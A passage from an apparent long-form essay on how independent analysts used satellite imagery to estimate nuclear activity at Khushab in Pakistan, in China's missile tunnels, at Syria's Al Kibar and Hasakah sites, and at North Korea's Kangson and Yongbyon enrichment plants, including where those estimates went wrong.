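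The two sides also disagreed about the order of construction. The Institute's expert said that builders put up the vessel first and then the shielding around it. Earlier images had shown the metal rings stacked outside the building at Khushab, and the Institute believed that a crane had lifted them in for workers to weld together. Cochran replied that NRX's builders could not have installed the vessel before at least the base of the shield, because the vessel sat on steel plates supported by the concrete structure. India made Dhruva's vessel in a workshop, where machinists could work precisely, and he found that manufacturers also shipped the vessels of much larger Canadian power reactors to their sites in one piece. If Pakistan did the same, a half-finished reactor hall would contain a ring of shielding but not yet a vessel.

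The Institute objected that NRX and CIRUS were designs from before 1960 and that Pakistan was unlikely to return to them. Cochran replied that he was claiming only that a ring was not necessarily a vessel, not that Pakistan had returned to those designs. His point was enough to undermine the Institute's argument, because every step after the first depended on what the ring was.

Cochran's dimensions also show the weakness of the second step. Dhruva produces 100 MWt in a vessel 3.72 meters wide. By the rule Lewis had heard, a 5-meter version of Dhruva with the same proportions would produce about 240 MWt, and a 5-meter version of NRX about 270. Both results are close to Savannah River's starting power and about a quarter of the Institute's figure.

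Some of Cochran's arguments were weaker. He agreed that building size is a poor guide to power, but still took Khushab's footprint as a sign that it was closer to Dhruva. Khushab covered about 4,550 square meters, compared with 5,000 for Dhruva, while a Savannah River building was more than twice as large. Yet he also showed that the hall around a Savannah River reactor was probably smaller than Dhruva's, although the American reactor eventually ran at over twenty times the power. He estimated Khushab's power at 40 to 100 MWt, which would mean roughly 8 to 21 kilograms of plutonium a year.

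Cochran did propose a good test, which was to wait until Pakistan built the cooling system and then measure it. The first Khushab reactor had a row of eight cooling cells, about 58 meters long and 10 wide. Russian data from the 1950s suggested that towers of this type could remove 0.093 to 0.116 megawatts per square meter, so the row could handle about 54 to 67 megawatts, and perhaps less in Khushab's hot summers. A 1,000 MWt reactor would need at least fifteen times as much area, or a different kind of tower. Cochran wrote that building 8 to 16 similar cells for the second reactor would be strong evidence that its power was 50 to 100 MWt. Analysts now estimate the power of AI data centers from their cooling equipment in much the same way.

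In 2006 the second reactor had no cooling system to measure, so the Institute could not repeat its check from 2000. It did have other evidence against a giant reactor. Albright and Brannan calculated that such a reactor would need 100 to 150 tonnes of heavy water, while Pakistan's plant at Khushab made an estimated 13 tonnes a year. They also doubted that Pakistan could extract the plutonium from all the fuel it would use. But they offered these shortages as possible reasons why construction was slow.

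### The officials and the India deal

American officials already knew about the reactor. They told the New York Times that it was about as large as the first one and might replace it. A State Department spokesman said that it would be less than a tenth as capable as the Institute claimed. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Pakistani Pu Reactor and Reprocessing*, a National Security Council spokesman called the estimate "wrong." Lewis found Cochran's rebuttal "pretty compelling."

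The officials had a reason to play the reactor down. President George W. Bush wanted Congress to allow sales of civilian nuclear technology to India, which, like Pakistan, had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a rapid buildup in Pakistan would make India less likely to limit its own weapons program. Lewis, citing the Washington Post, noted that the administration had not told Congress about the reactor. He guessed that an opponent of the deal had leaked the story through the Institute. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that diplomatic observers in Washington found the timing significant. Nobody has shown that the leak happened, and the Institute's argument that a bigger Pakistani arsenal might drive India to expand its own did not depend on a leak.

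The report alarmed some lawmakers who already opposed the deal (AFP 2006), and the administration publicly urged Pakistan not to use the reactor for weapons. But the House of Representatives passed the bill by 359 votes to 68 two days later, and Bush signed a final version that December. The large estimate had no obvious effect on the outcome. The dispute about size may have helped the administration, because its spokesmen could attack the estimate rather than explain why Congress had not heard about the reactor.

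The Institute had the better argument on one point. In its August paper, it argued that the new reactor could not simply be a replacement for the first, since Pakistan had started building it soon after the first began operating and was in no hurry to finish. Pakistan kept the first reactor running and later built a third and a fourth.

### Later estimates for Khushab

In October 2006, the Institute's *Update on the Construction of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) maintained that the images showed a far more powerful reactor than Cochran thought. But *Update on Khushab Plutonium Production Reactor Construction Projects in Pakistan* (Albright and Brannan, 2009), which described the nearly finished second reactor and the third one beside it, gave no power estimate for either. It still identified a similar cylinder in the third building as the reactor vessel.

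After Pakistan began building a fourth reactor in 2011, Albright and Brannan wrote that the three new reactors together would let it double its yearly output of weapons, according to the publisher's summary of their article. Under the Institute's 2006 estimate, the second reactor alone would have made twenty times as much plutonium as the first. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2015), a group of independent experts, estimated the output of each of the four reactors at about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. At that rate, all four together would make about a fifth of what the Institute had once expected from the second alone.

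In *Khushab Reactors Operational While New Construction Progresses* (Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, 2016), the Institute estimated that Pakistan had made a total of about 205 kilograms of plutonium (range 185 to 230) by the end of 2014. The paper does not mention the Institute's estimate from ten years earlier, which put a single reactor's production at about that much per year.

These later numbers are unconfirmed, because no inspector has measured the reactors and the Institute's total also rests on assumptions about power. The cooling towers have not settled the question of power as clearly as Cochran hoped. According to Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015), the newer reactors could each make twice as much plutonium as the first. Mansoor Ahmed, a Pakistani specialist, broadly agreed but thought it speculative to infer higher power from additional towers.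 He said the first reactor was also designed to make tritium and other isotopes, which takes neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium. An operator may also build more cooling than it needs, so the towers show only the most power a reactor could sustain.

In *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis* (Patton, 2012), Tamara Patton tried to improve the measurements by working out objects' three-dimensional sizes from flat images, and used the results to estimate the plutonium capacity of the Khushab reactors. Better measurements help when the analyst knows what the object is, but they would not have helped in 2006, when everyone accepted the 5 meters and disagreed about what was 5 meters wide. The remaining disagreement is roughly a factor of two, compared with a factor of twenty then.

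### China's tunnels

Phillip Karber's estimate for China relied even less on what was visible in images. Karber had advised the US secretary of defense on strategy during the Cold War and later taught at Georgetown. According to a Wall Street Journal column quoted by China Digital Times, the Pentagon asked him in 2008 to look into the tunnels where China kept its nuclear missiles. Vice, citing the Washington Post, reported that he and a small group of students spent about three years translating hundreds of documents and searching satellite images.

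The figure for the tunnels' total length came from the Chinese military, which announced in December 2009 that its missile force had dug 3,000 miles of them, half in the previous 15 years. Chinese media called the network the Underground Great Wall. Satellite images can show entrances, roads and heaps of dug-out rock, but they cannot confirm such a length or show what is inside.

Karber asked why China would dig so much tunnel for only 300 or so warheads, the number American intelligence was thought to attribute to it, and he suggested in his study that it might have as many as 3,000. He was assuming that China would build only as much tunnel as it needed to hold its warheads. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment replied that a country afraid of a first strike could well dig 3,000 miles of tunnel to protect a small force. Empty stretches are useful because they make it harder for an attacker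 to know where the missiles are. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, made the same case in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*. There is no normal ratio of tunnel length to warheads, so the number of warheads can't be worked out from the length of the tunnels.

That left the Chinese sources. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, spent months tracing them, with trips to Hong Kong and a university library in California. In *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki, 2011), he concluded that Karber's numbers came from Chinese bloggers asking about figures they had seen on the internet. One of Karber's slides had listed "Chinese statements" that China had 3,500 warheads, but none of the slide's sources supported this, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Quacks and Clucks*. The most detailed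 was a 2007 blog post by a Chinese student abroad, who asked readers whether the number could really be 2,350. In Arms Control Wonk (2011), Lewis also went through the sources and traced the number to a writer named Yang Zheng.

Several web pages repeating one number can look like independent confirmation. Karber's students had the language skills, which most satellite analysts lack, to find such pages, but finding a statement in Chinese does not establish how its author knew. Kulacki noted in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (Kulacki, 2011) that he was disputing only Karber's warhead count, which was 10 to 15 times most estimates, and that most of Karber's work was about the tunnels.

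Hans Kristensen disputed the estimate in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011). He and Lewis both argued that China had too little plutonium for that many warheads. At 4 to 5 kilograms each, 3,000 warheads would need 12 to 15 tonnes. Independent estimates at the time put China's military stock at around 2 tonnes, enough for 400 or 500. Those estimates were uncertain, but China could not have hidden a stock six times as large just by digging tunnels, because making it would have required much greater output from plutonium reactors that American intelligence had watched since the 1960s. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought that China had made 200 to 300 warheads and might have plutonium for several hundred more.

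Karber defended his estimate to the Washington Post by saying that he did not know how many warheads China had and that nobody else in the arms control community did either. This was true, and Kristensen had also said that only the Chinese government knew. But some estimates were still more plausible than others, and Karber had no evidence that China had enough plutonium for his. He had a stronger case for asking people to pay attention to the tunnels, which few outside the government had studied in such detail.

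Congress focused more on the tunnels than on the warheads. The defense authorization act for 2013 ordered the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, to report on whether conventional and nuclear weapons could destroy the network and its contents. The commander, General Robert Kehler, had already rejected the high warhead estimates in August 2012, when he told journalists that he believed the Chinese arsenal was "in the range of several hundred" warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*. By then a retired Russian general had also published a high estimate, and the Federation worried that such numbers were becoming accepted as fact on the internet.

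China has since expanded its arsenal faster than at any other time in its history, but recent estimates are still around a fifth of Karber's 3,000 warheads. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and would probably pass 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI's estimate for January 2025 was about 600. Kulacki, who had objected strongly to Karber's warhead count, accepted the evidence for the buildup. In *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* (Kulacki, 2024), he wrote that satellite images left little doubt that China was building hundreds of new missile silos, though they could not show why.

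## Syria: a reactor missed and a cotton mill suspected

At Khushab and in China, analysts had the right place but got a quantity wrong. In two Syrian cases, the error came earlier, in identifying the facility itself. A secret reactor stood in the open near Al Kibar, on the Euphrates, for about six years, and no outside group identified it until after Israel bombed it in September 2007. At Hasakah, in the northeast, officials suspected that a cotton mill was a uranium enrichment plant, and press reports made the suspicion public in November 2011.

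### A reactor with few signatures

Syria began building the reactor around late July 2001. Pabian notes that the only public way to establish this date was with coarse images, whose pixels were 80 to 250 meters wide. The building was 47 meters square, so it filled about a third of even the smallest of those pixels. Someone who already knew the coordinates could search the archive for when the ground changed, but anyone else would have had no reason to examine that spot.

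This reactor never ran, so it produced none of the heat that analysts usually use to find reactors. It also had no cooling tower, since a reactor beside a large river can do without one. Syria hid most of the other signatures. Pabian writes that the builders chose a remote site that the terrain helped hide, put much of the reactor below ground, buried the utility lines and kept visible security to a minimum. A false outer shell made the building look like one of the Byzantine fortresses along that stretch of the Euphrates.

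In a May 2008 study quoted in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), the Institute's David Albright and Paul Brannan wrote that Syrian engineers had gone to "astonishing lengths" to conceal the features that normally give a reactor away. They drew on what American officials had told them. James Acton, the physicist who later criticized Karber's reasoning about China's tunnels, had been saying that the Syrian building could not have been close to completion because it lacked the tall ventilation stack of North Korea's similar reactor. In *Syria's Short Stack*, Acton (2008) admitted that he was wrong. American experts believed that Syria had hidden the ventilation system and could have added a stack after the reactor started.

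### Finding the site after the raid

Israel said nothing for nearly a month after its raid of September 6, 2007, and Syria at first denied that Israel had hit anything. Officials in both countries then acknowledged that Israel had struck a target in Syria, according to Arms Control Today's *Clues Emerge Surrounding Airstrike in Syria*. On October 1, President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the target was a building "related to the military." Officials in Israel and the United States leaked the story, and by October 19 American news organizations had reported that the target was a reactor project, that it resembled a North Korean reactor and that Israel had recruited a spy to take photographs inside. The Israeli military did not confirm that the target was a suspected reactor until March 2018, as WBOI's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed A Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor In 2007* (2018)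 reported.

The Institute then obtained a DigitalGlobe image of a large part of eastern Syria along the Euphrates, taken on August 10, four weeks before the raid. After a long search, Albright and Brannan picked out a tall square building about 780 meters from the river (*Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, 2007). An apparent pump station on the bank directly west of the building could have supplied a reactor with cooling water. Trucks and heavy machinery tracks suggested recent construction.

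Albright and Brannan compared the Syrian building with the reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea, which produces 20 to 25 megawatts of heat. The two buildings' outer walls were about the same length. The North Korean building has a taller section with a roof of about 32 by 24 meters. The Syrian roof had a faint square of 24 by 22 meters, where Albright and Brannan thought the builders might add a similar section. A reactor as powerful as the one at Yongbyon could make enough plutonium for about one weapon a year.

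Albright and Brannan cautiously labeled the building a "possible" reactor, and the full title of their report ended in a question mark. They also had a check that outside analysts rarely get. The Institute had given a draft to the Washington Post, which showed the pictures to officials and experts who knew the site. They said there was a strong and credible possibility that it was the target. Albright was "pretty convinced" that Syria had been building a reactor, according to The New York Sun's *Experts*.

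He and Brannan were right about the site and the type of reactor, but they underestimated how far construction had progressed. They wrote that the Syrian building was not far enough along for a definitive comparison. They thought an upper roof might be added later, but the flat roof was part of the disguise. Like Acton, they assumed Syria had not yet built something it had already built and hidden.

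The labeled August image makes the reactor look easier to spot than it would have been before the raid, when analysts had to ask whether any country had a secret reactor anywhere. By October, the Institute knew that Israel had bombed something in Syria and that officials believed it was a reactor of North Korean design. It only had to find the best match in one region, and a square building of the right size near a pump station was enough for that. Without those leads, a search for these features would mostly have turned up farms, workshops and barracks, because farmers along the Euphrates also use pumps and hardly any large, plain buildings near a river are reactors.

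Identifying the site depended heavily on when the image was taken. An older image, which Google Earth posted on October 23, the date on the Institute's report, showed the building but no pump station or secondary building. Albright and Brannan thought the site's purpose would have been very difficult to work out without the pump station. Arms control bloggers called the site the "Box on the Euphrates," which fairly describes what someone without the leaks would have seen in that image.

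American intelligence agencies also had more than images. In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), CIA director Michael Hayden began his account of the discovery with cooperation between Syria and North Korea that dated from the late 1990s. Outside analysts knew roughly where to look for Natanz from an exile group's announcement, but they had no such tip about Al Kibar until after it was bombed.

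### Ruins, skeptics and inspectors

By October 24 the building was gone. The Institute compared an image from that day with the one from August and concluded that it had found the right site, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funded its work. Two readers then noticed that part of a nearby hill was missing. The Institute for Science and International Security (2007) reported that Syria had bulldozed the hill and used the earth to bury the foundation. *New Construction at Syrian Site* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2008) describes new construction on the spot in an image from January 9, 2008. The Institute's first report could hardly have prompted the demolition, since it came out only a day before the October image was taken.

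The clearance made an inspection harder and looked suspicious, as the work at Parchin did later. In a statement reproduced by EBSCO, the White House said that the cover-up strengthened its case. But a government might also clear away the remains of a secret conventional military building, so these pictures gave little evidence of what the building had been.

Several experts doubted that the Syrian site was a reactor, including the nonproliferation specialist Joseph Cirincione, according to NTI. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, thought a nuclear facility unlikely after experts had examined the satellite images, according to Jungle World's *Assads Geheimnis* (2008). He was wrong, but his doubt was reasonable based on the images alone, which showed nothing unique to a reactor.

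Photographs from inside the building changed many minds. On April 24, 2008, American intelligence officials briefed Congress and presented a video with pictures of what appeared to be a reactor vessel under construction. "Well, finally, some evidence," Jeffrey Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) as news of the briefing came out. He accepted that Al Kibar was a reactor but still questioned its size. In Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), he wrote that he and others saw differences from Yongbyon suggesting that the Syrian reactor might have been quite a bit smaller. The Institute had based its power estimate on the outside of the building, which is only a loose guide to the size of the core.

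IAEA inspectors visited the cleared site once, in 2008. They found particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said had come from Israel's missiles, according to the Jewish Policy Center. That explanation was weak because uranium munitions normally use depleted uranium. Syria refused further visits, and in May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the agency's board found Syria in noncompliance and referred it to the Security Council. China and Russia opposed any Council action, arguing that the bombing had ended the program.

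A few technical critics remained unconvinced. One was Yousry Abushady, a nuclear engineer who had worked at the IAEA for 23 years. He went through the American video frame by frame and became certain that the case for a reactor was false, according to Porter (2017). In a comment for SIPRI, Kelley argued that analysts had ignored or misread important indicators, including features that the bombed site shared with another facility nearby.

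Inspectors got the access they needed only after Assad fell in December 2024. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that samples taken in 2024 at one of three locations connected to the reactor contained uranium from human activity. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site, where inspectors in August found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. The IAEA has now confirmed that the building Israel bombed was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel itself (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the reactor was gas-cooled and used graphite, as the Institute had inferred in 2007 from the building's shape.

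Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, said the reactor "was almost completed" (Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). The findings remove the basis for Abushady's objection. The Institute said the findings held no surprises, but it still did not know the full scope of the project or of North Korea's help.

### The mill at Hasakah

Nobody outside government had searched for a reactor at Al Kibar, but IAEA investigators did search for a hidden enrichment plant. A. Q. Khan, the former head of Pakistan's enrichment program, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the investigators believed he had sold it to another government as well. They searched satellite images of the Middle East and, after a Kuwaiti newspaper claimed in 2006 that Syria had a secret nuclear program in Hasakah, picked out the largest industrial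 complex in the city.

The layout of the Syrian complex resembled the plans for an enrichment plant that Khan's network had given Libya. A former UN investigator told the Associated Press that the match was almost exact, with a large building surrounded by three smaller workshops in the same arrangement and similar parking lots. *New signs of Syria-Pakistan nuke tie* (2011), the AP story as published in Dawn, also described letters from 1998 in which a Syrian official proposed cooperation with Khan. It reported that the complex now seemed to be a cotton-spinning plant and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear work there. But it called the similarity an "unlikely coincidence" and took it as a sign that Syria might have pursued uranium as well as plutonium.

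Lewis had already heard that reporters were asking about the site and published its location in October in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011). He matched ground photographs to the satellite image and concluded that the site was most likely the Hasaka Spinning Factory, whose website had many pictures of textile machines. He also listed some odd details. A truck with a mounted machine gun had followed two visiting filmmakers around Hasakah in 2009. A long shed near the factory looked to him like a munitions store. The oldest archived copy of the factory's website dated from November 2007, two months after the Israeli raid, so Syria might have created the website as a cover.

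A reader then pointed out that the site had no high-voltage lines, which a textile factory would need as much as a centrifuge plant would. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), Lewis wondered whether Syria had buried them, which he thought would be an excellent sign of concealment. Syria had buried the lines at Al Kibar. Once people suspect a site, they can count even a missing feature as evidence against it.

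One of Lewis's students, Anna Erokhina, found Arabic articles that dated the company to 1976 and its East German machines to 1983. But by then nobody disputed that the factory made textiles. The allegation was that Syria had originally built it for centrifuges. A current image could not disprove that, and a visit might not have either. In *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria?*, Hibbs (2011) thought it possible that the site had never been nuclear, but warned that if it had been, Syria would very probably have scrubbed it clean.

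The German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger settled the matter by telephone. A commenter on Lewis's blog had suggested that Germans should be able to check the story about East German machines. Krüger started with the manufacturers' logos on the equipment in the company's photographs. A representative of one firm confirmed that it had installed machines there in 2003, and remembered workers throwing out old ones made by Textima, an East German state company. Krüger then called a successor to Textima in Chemnitz and asked its chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, whether he knew the factory, and Grobe said he had built it.

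Grobe had been chief engineer from the spring of 1981 until the Syrians took over the factory in April 1984. He described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles. The three buildings beside it were warehouses for finished goods, raw cotton and raw polyester. The factory spun a blend of two-thirds cotton and one-third polyester, which Grobe said was why the warehouses differed in size.

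Lewis checked the date against a Landsat image from May 1984. The factory appears only as a faint blue box, but he showed it was in the right place by lining up the river and roads with a recent picture, and two colleagues agreed. In Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), which also included Krüger's account, Lewis noted that Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was in January 1984, long after construction began. In the Associated Press' *Engineer*, Grobe said that the factory was completed in 1981 and that an East German state company had drawn the blueprints based on Syrian plans from the mid-1970s. Either date is too early for a building based on Khan's designs.

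The matching floor plan had been weak evidence from the start. Many factories have one large hall with smaller buildings around it, and investigators who search a whole region for that layout will probably find it somewhere. The Libyan plans even showed where the toilet paper holders went, but a satellite image shows only outlines. Nobody had published the plans either, so outsiders could not judge how close the match was, as Lewis complained in Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011). He later suggested that any resemblance might not be a coincidence, because Khan's network could have designed the Libyan plant to look like a textile factory. The letters to Khan showed that a Syrian official was interested in nuclear cooperation in 1998, but they had no bearing on why East German engineers had put up this building in the early 1980s.

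The suspicion still reached the policy debate. The Washington Institute, a think tank, urged the American government to use the "new revelations" to press Syria for full inspections, and proposed measuring the thickness of the factory's concrete floor. Three well-informed people told Lewis they had known about the site before he wrote about it. He argued that the rumor was already influencing policy in private, and that publishing it had allowed people to test it. Krüger's calls support the second point, since they succeeded only because a reader had seen the allegation and known what to ask.

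Even after Grobe came forward, a diplomat told the Associated Press that investigators still wanted to visit. In 2026 the IAEA said that Syria should have declared the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store, but it did not list an enrichment plant.

### Qusayr

In 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Syria might have an underground reactor or enrichment plant near Qusayr, close to the Lebanese border, or might be keeping fuel from Al Kibar there. In 2018 Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, in *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, could not confirm any of this from commercial images or say what the site was for. They found some features consistent with the magazine's account, but an underground store for ordinary weapons would also have guarded entrances and heaps of dug-out rock. Albright hoped that publication would draw interest and help answer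 the remaining questions, according to The Times of Israel's *Suspicious site near Lebanon border 'warrants inspection'*. The Institute returned to Qusayr that September in a paper subtitled "Uncertainties Still Abound."

The 2026 discovery weakens the claim about the fuel. The uranium metal was at an undeclared location outside Damascus, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), though Syria could have moved it since 2015. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel had closely watched Site 99 for the previous two years, believing that Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project there, and that very few people knew about it. According to Ynet, the IAEA has not said whether it found the fuel at this site. Uranium metal is so dense that 73 tonnes takes up only about 4 cubic meters, so Syria could have stored it in almost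 any building.

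## North Korea: enrichment plants, missile bases and headlines

Inspectors settled the Syrian case once a new government let them in. North Korea has kept them out since 2009, so outsiders' knowledge of its enrichment plants comes largely from what its government has chosen to show. It showed a hall of centrifuges to an American visitor in 2010, and it published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, inspecting others in 2024 and 2026. Between 2010 and 2024, analysts argued about a building called Kangson using little more than satellite images. In 2018 and 2019, during nuclear talks, they also published images of missile and rocket sites, and the dispute was mostly about what newspapers and politicians read into them.

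### The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon

On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker and two Stanford colleagues two projects at Yongbyon. The first was the construction site of a small light-water reactor, the usual type in nuclear power stations. David Albright and Paul Brannan had already found it in satellite images, although the officials said work had begun only on July 31. The second was an enrichment plant, which outside analysts had missed even though they could see its building in any picture of the complex.

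Hecker had believed that North Korea had a few small cascades, which are groups of centrifuges connected so that gas passes from one to the next. From an observation deck, he saw two long halls with more than a thousand machines. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) reports the chief engineer's figures of 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Hecker calculated that such a plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if the operators rearranged the cascades, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for weapons. He could not confirm that the machines were running.

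The building had once been used to make metal fuel rods for North Korea's plutonium reactor. Hecker had been inside in February 2008 to check that the North Koreans had disabled the equipment. The officials told him they had started work on the enrichment plant in April 2009, around the time North Korea expelled the inspectors. Workers rebuilt the whole interior and renovated the outside, and later images show a long blue roof. An analyst who noticed the roof would have seen what looked like repairs to an old factory. The new reactor was much easier to spot because it began as a pit 40 by 50 meters.

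North Korea had given analysts reason to look for signs of enrichment when it announced in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. Hecker also cites two published studies of the program. But the announcement had not said where the plant was, and the plant was considerably larger than he and most others had estimated. Analysts also thought they knew what this building was for, and in 2008 they had been right.

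Hecker worried most that North Korea might have another plant of the same size or larger, set up to make weapon-grade uranium. He thought it would be hard to find, since outsiders had failed to detect this one in the middle of a site they watched closely.

### Kangson

In 2018, researchers named a candidate for the second plant, a large building near Chollima, just west of Pyongyang, which they called Kangson. The article that made it public, reproduced as PROFMEX's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site*, had a headline that went further than its main expert, Jeffrey Lewis, did. Lewis said his team could not tell whether Kangson was an enrichment plant. He said only that the building was suitable, with several signatures consistent with enrichment and "no obvious inconsistencies."

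One of those signatures was the size of the main building, which had about 5,500 to 6,000 square meters of floor space, close to that of the plant that A. Q. Khan's network designed for Libya. Construction had begun in 2001, and a wall about a kilometer long surrounded the site. Snow melted on the roof, which suggested that something inside gave off heat all year. An obelisk and a monument or mural suggested that a leader had visited, although state media had never reported a visit. An American government source also said this was the secret enrichment site that intelligence agencies called Kangson.

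Apart from the official's statement, these clues were weak. Many North Korean factories have walls and monuments. An image from January 2003 shows snow melting on the roof while workers were still fitting out the interior, so the heat did not have to come from centrifuges. The official's statement was stronger evidence, but readers could not examine the basis for it.

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (December 2020) argued that the building was more likely a machine shop that made centrifuge parts. It was published with a history of the enrichment program by Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA. The article's main objections concerned the inside of the building. The arrangement of windows in the 2003 image suggested more than one floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that damp vibration and weigh several hundred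 kilograms each, so they are unlikely to be on an upper floor, and putting them under a heavy floor would be risky in an earthquake. Images of the unfinished building also showed roof windows, which machine shops often have, and a central hall that looked taller than the six meters needed for Pakistani-type centrifuges.

Other objections concerned missing equipment. Centrifuge halls need steady temperatures, and air conditioning units are visible at Yongbyon and at Pakistan's Kahuta plant, but 38 North found none at Kangson. It also found no workshops for maintaining centrifuges and no place to prepare new machines and clean old ones. A full plant of this size should also send or receive 40 to 60 standard cylinders a year of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. A United Nations panel had reported in August 2020 that the governments watching Kangson had not noticed any cylinders.

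This was a more careful argument than the original, and 38 North granted that only an inspection could establish what the building was for. But the argument assumed that North Korea would have built its second plant much like those in other countries. A missing feature is useful evidence only if analysts have good reason to think it would be visible, and the missing cylinders fit on ordinary trucks, so workers could load and unload them indoors. At Kangson analysts took missing equipment as a sign of innocence, whereas at Hasakah the lack of power lines had made a cotton mill look more suspicious.

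### The photographs of 2024

On September 13, 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim inspecting rows of centrifuges but did not make clear where he was. Analysts already knew that workers had begun building an annex at Kangson earlier that year. NK News' *North Korea expanding suspected uranium enrichment site, satellite imagery shows* reported that the annex ran along the back of the main building, with a new wall about 120 meters long and 12 meters out from the old one. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reported that Lewis's colleagues at the James Martin Center compared the photographs with satellite images and concluded that Kim had probably been at Kangson.

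Heinonen still disagreed. He told Daily NK that the buildings at Kangson were two or three stories high and that putting centrifuges on the ground floor with offices above them would make no sense. He also noted that images of the annex under construction showed partitions, which would suit offices or storerooms better than centrifuges. Jacob Bogle, the coin dealer who maps North Korea in the evenings, thought Kim had been at Kangson. But he agreed that the annex was probably not for more centrifuges and suggested it would hold equipment for running the existing ones, according to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*.

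The IAEA has since sided with those who thought Kangson was an enrichment plant. By June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, was comparing a new building at Yongbyon to Kangson (UN News, 2025). In August 2026 the agency reported signs that enrichment had begun in the Kangson annex that January, according to Egypt Independent. If that is right, Heinonen and Bogle both misjudged the annex. The agency has no inspectors there either, so its view also depends on satellite images, state photographs and information from member governments. Its view is strong evidence, but falls short of the on-site confirmation that inspectors eventually provided at Natanz and Al Kibar.

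### The newer building at Yongbyon

Work on the new building at Yongbyon started in mid-December 2024, and the outside was finished by early June 2025. Grossi drew attention to it that month, saying that its dimensions and features were similar to those of Kangson. CSIS then located it in an image from June 6 and used older images to date the construction. Its analysts said they needed more information to confirm the building's purpose.

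38 North studied images from October and November 2025 and described a heavily guarded, two-story building with a central hall measuring about 120 by 47 meters, according to The Independent. By then 38 North, too, was noting the building's resemblance to Kangson. In April 2026, CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) reported that the building had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units. Grossi said in Seoul that month that, judging by the outside of the plant, he expected a significant increase in North Korea's enrichment capacity, but that it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

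At this stage the identification relied on the Yongbyon building's similarity to one at Kangson, which no inspector had entered either. If analysts were wrong about Kangson, they could also be wrong about Yongbyon. North Korea removed most of that doubt on June 3, when Kim toured a new enrichment plant and state media again published photographs. Five days later Grossi told the IAEA's board that the layout inside matched what the agency had seen of the Yongbyon building from above, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. In its August 28 report, the agency called the building Yongbyon's second enrichment facility.

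The photographs showed cascades on both floors. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports that the IAEA thinks the building has room for 28 cascades. The photographs undercut the most detailed objection to identifying Kangson as an enrichment plant, that nobody would put centrifuges in a building with a heavy upper floor, because North Korea did so in a building of much the same design. They do not prove that it arranged Kangson the same way, but analysts can no longer rule out a building just because it has two stories.

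The extra floor also affects estimates of capacity. 38 North had calculated that Kangson's halls could hold 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges on one level. If the cascades in the new building are as large as those Hecker saw, with about 330 machines each, 28 of them would contain more than 9,000. The cascades may be larger or smaller, but an analyst who measured the roof perfectly and assumed one floor would have underestimated capacity by nearly a factor of two.

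VERTIC, a nongovernmental group in London that specializes in checking treaty compliance, has estimated North Korea's total enrichment capacity. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate as 90,900 SWU a year for Yongbyon and Kangson together, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The estimated capacity is more than eleven times what the chief engineer claimed in 2010. VERTIC had photographs of the machines as well as the outlines of the buildings, but it still had to assume the output of each centrifuge, as was the case at Natanz.

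### Thirteen missile bases

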